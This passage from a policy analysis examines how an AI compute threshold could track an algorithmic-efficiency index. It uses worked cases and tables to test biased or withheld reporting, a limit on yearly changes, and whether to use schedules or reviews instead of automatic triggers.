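The threshold in force when a training run begins should also apply to the resulting model, for up to 18 months. This would help developers plan, since a company would not start a run without duties and then acquire them because the threshold fell midway. The time limit stops companies from keeping an old run open to avoid a lower threshold. This too is an inference, prompted by California's requirement that reviewers consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply.

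### Four tests of the rule

In the first test, the custodian is honest and efficiency triples every year. In the second, efficiency also triples, but the custodian reports a factor of 2.5. In the third, the custodian rebases the index. The old method shows efficiency tripling each year, but during the third year the custodian publishes a better method, which shows that it has been quadrupling all along. In the fourth, efficiency triples every year except the third, when it rises fivefold, and the custodian never publishes the index for that year. All four tests make the generous assumption that the shadow index is accurate throughout.

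| Case | Threshold in year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Correct figure for year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Steady small bias | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Rebasing | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^22 |
| Withheld index | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

**Honest reporting.** No special clause comes into play. The limit is never reached, and the threshold is right every year.

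**Steady small bias.** The official index is too low by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.7 after three and 2.07 after four. The comparison clause does not apply until that fourth year. The panel corrects the index in time for the fifth update, but the limit allows only part of the correction that year, and the threshold is not right until the sixth. The rule therefore lets a dishonest custodian exempt models that the law should cover for four years. A more careful custodian would stop at a factor of 1.9 and never face the review. The clause caps the bias but does not eliminate it.

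**Rebasing.** The old method still applies in the third year, so the threshold is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the new method it would have been 1.6 × 10^24. The recalculated series stands at 64 and the official index at 27, a factor of 2.4, so the panel must decide whether to correct the past. If it agrees to the correction, the limit spreads the change over several years. The threshold is 1.9 times its correct level in the fourth year, 1.5 times in the fifth and 1.2 times in the sixth, and is correct in the seventh. This gives developers time to prepare, but some models escape the threshold for three more years.

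Without an adjustment clause, the same discovery would have let the custodian choose among three thresholds. Under the clause, the custodian had no such choice, but the panel could have refused the correction. Some discretion is unavoidable when a method proves wrong, and the clause gives it to people who did not produce the number and who must publish their reasons.

If the index is withheld for a year, the fallback repeats the previous year's tripling, which leaves the threshold 1.7 times too high. A freeze would leave it at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, five times too high. When the index returns in the fourth year, it includes the missing year's gain, and the threshold drops by the permitted factor of five to the correct level. Whoever withheld the index gains a modest exemption for one year.

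Copying the Treasury's refusal to replace its October figure would be a mistake for an AI efficiency index. A bond payment has to be final because investors have already received the money, but a threshold applies again every year. An error left in a chain-linked index would also carry over into every later figure.

### The price of the limit

The limit protects developers from a false jump in the index, but it also delays the response to a real one. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold a year, the custodian reports it honestly and the rule allows only fivefold:

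| Year | Correct threshold | Threshold with the limit | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 8 |

In the third year, a developer could train a model with seven times the intended amount of compute and owe nothing under the law.

Defenders of the limit can reply that it does little harm when a burst of progress is short. If efficiency rises tenfold in one year and triples in each of the next two, the threshold is twice as high as it should be after the first year, 1.2 times as high after the second, and correct after the third. The error keeps growing only if progress stays above fivefold a year. But Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives tenfold a year as his best guess, so the limit might apply every year.

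A higher limit would reduce this error but give less protection against a bad number. With a twentyfold limit, a false jump could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in one year. A better solution is to keep the factor of five and require the panel to meet whenever the limit has applied two years in a row. The panel could then publicly authorise a larger step, after checking whether the progress was real.

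### Should an index trigger anything?

Some critics would object to the custodian's independence, because a threshold decides who must obey a law, and voters can't remove a protected statistician as they can the legislators who set it. The legislature could partly answer this objection by deciding what level of ability the law should cover, how far the threshold may move and who reviews it, and leaving the measurement to the custodian. Arnold and Bernardo's purpose clause would also help, since it could confine updates to models that are the most advanced in some field or that materially increase a named risk.

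Whether the index should give more weight to coding or to biology is partly a technical question and partly a judgement about which dangers matter. The legislature should therefore specify in the law which kinds of ability the index covers. If it leaves that choice to the custodian, critics would be right to say that an unelected official is making policy.

A more serious objection is that the index is too uncertain to trigger anything. A major reason for an automatic rule is that it takes the decision away from people with an interest in it. When respectable estimates imply thresholds that differ by a factor of thousands after three years, whoever picks the method makes the decision instead. The index would suit a category in EU statistics law. According to Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics*, an amendment allows offices to publish "statistics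 under development", which need not meet every quality standard as long as the office labels them clearly. It would be odd to use a number with that label to decide who is fined.

Heim and Koessler add that even a perfect efficiency index would measure ability, when the law is about risk. Society may get better at defending itself against models of a given ability, which would make those models less dangerous over time. Efficiency gains therefore set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. They accept that a threshold could move automatically, but want regulators to be able to override the changes.

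The best argument for an automatic trigger is that updates can stall without one, as the European Commission's hesitation over its own threshold suggests. Arnold and Bernardo expect updating clauses to disappear from bills unless somebody pushes for them, and note that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had none except an adjustment for inflation. Legislators were evidently comfortable with indexing when they already trusted the index.

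Barnett, discussing a ban on training above a threshold, gives another reason to err towards setting it low. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other governments could hardly verify that every copy had been deleted. A threshold that is too high for a single year could therefore do permanent damage, while one that is too low can be raised later. This argument is weaker for current laws, which require reports and evaluations, because a regulator can still impose those after a model has been trained. It still favours a low threshold, especially if the law also exempts models that have proved harmless after months of use, as Arnold and Bernardo suggest.

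### A schedule, a review, or both

A legislature could avoid the index by writing a schedule into the law, for example one that divides the threshold by three every year. Nobody could manipulate that number after the vote, and developers would know the threshold years ahead. But the schedule would be based on a guess, and if the guess was wrong, the threshold would be too. The table compares the schedule with the sample rule and with a review that is held but never leads to action.

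| Rule | Threshold after three years if efficiency doubles yearly | If it rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Schedule, divided by three a year | 3.7 × 10^24 (3.4 times too low) | 3.7 × 10^24 (37 times too high) |
| Honest, accurate index with the limit | 1.3 × 10^25 (correct) | 8.0 × 10^23 (8 times too high) |
| Review that never acts | 10^26 (8 times too high) | 10^26 (1,000 times too high) |

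An accurate index does best in both columns. But if a custodian reported a doubling when efficiency was rising tenfold, the threshold would be 125 times too high, which is worse than the schedule. Present methods could produce an error that large even if the custodian were honest. So a fixed schedule based on a guess can do better than a measured index if the measurement is poor enough or the custodian weak enough.

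Expert reviewers can consider what a formula leaves out, such as evidence that models of a certain size have turned out harmless. Heim and Koessler want regulators to examine the threshold at least every couple of months. Frequent reviews are sensible for gathering evidence, but changing the threshold that often would make it hard for developers to plan and give lobbyists many more decisions to influence. Monitoring frequently but deciding once a year, on a fixed date, would avoid most of these problems.

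Reviewers can always do nothing, which has the same effect as withholding the index. A default schedule can fix this weakness. The law would lower the threshold by a set factor each year unless the reviewers published, by a deadline, a reasoned decision to choose a different figure within fixed bounds. The efficiency index would be their main evidence, and anyone could compare their decision with it. If a minister delayed the index or underfunded the review, the threshold would still fall on schedule. In California and New York, the legislature would have to enact the schedule and grant the power to depart from it.

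This combination is an inference from the cases, and it fits the current evidence better than the sample rule does. Meanwhile, the custodian could publish the index for several years as a statistic under development, with no legal effect. If estimates from independent methods stayed within a factor of two of one another for three years, legislators would have a reasonable basis for letting the index change the threshold automatically. If the estimates diverged further, legislators would find out before any company's duties depended on the index.
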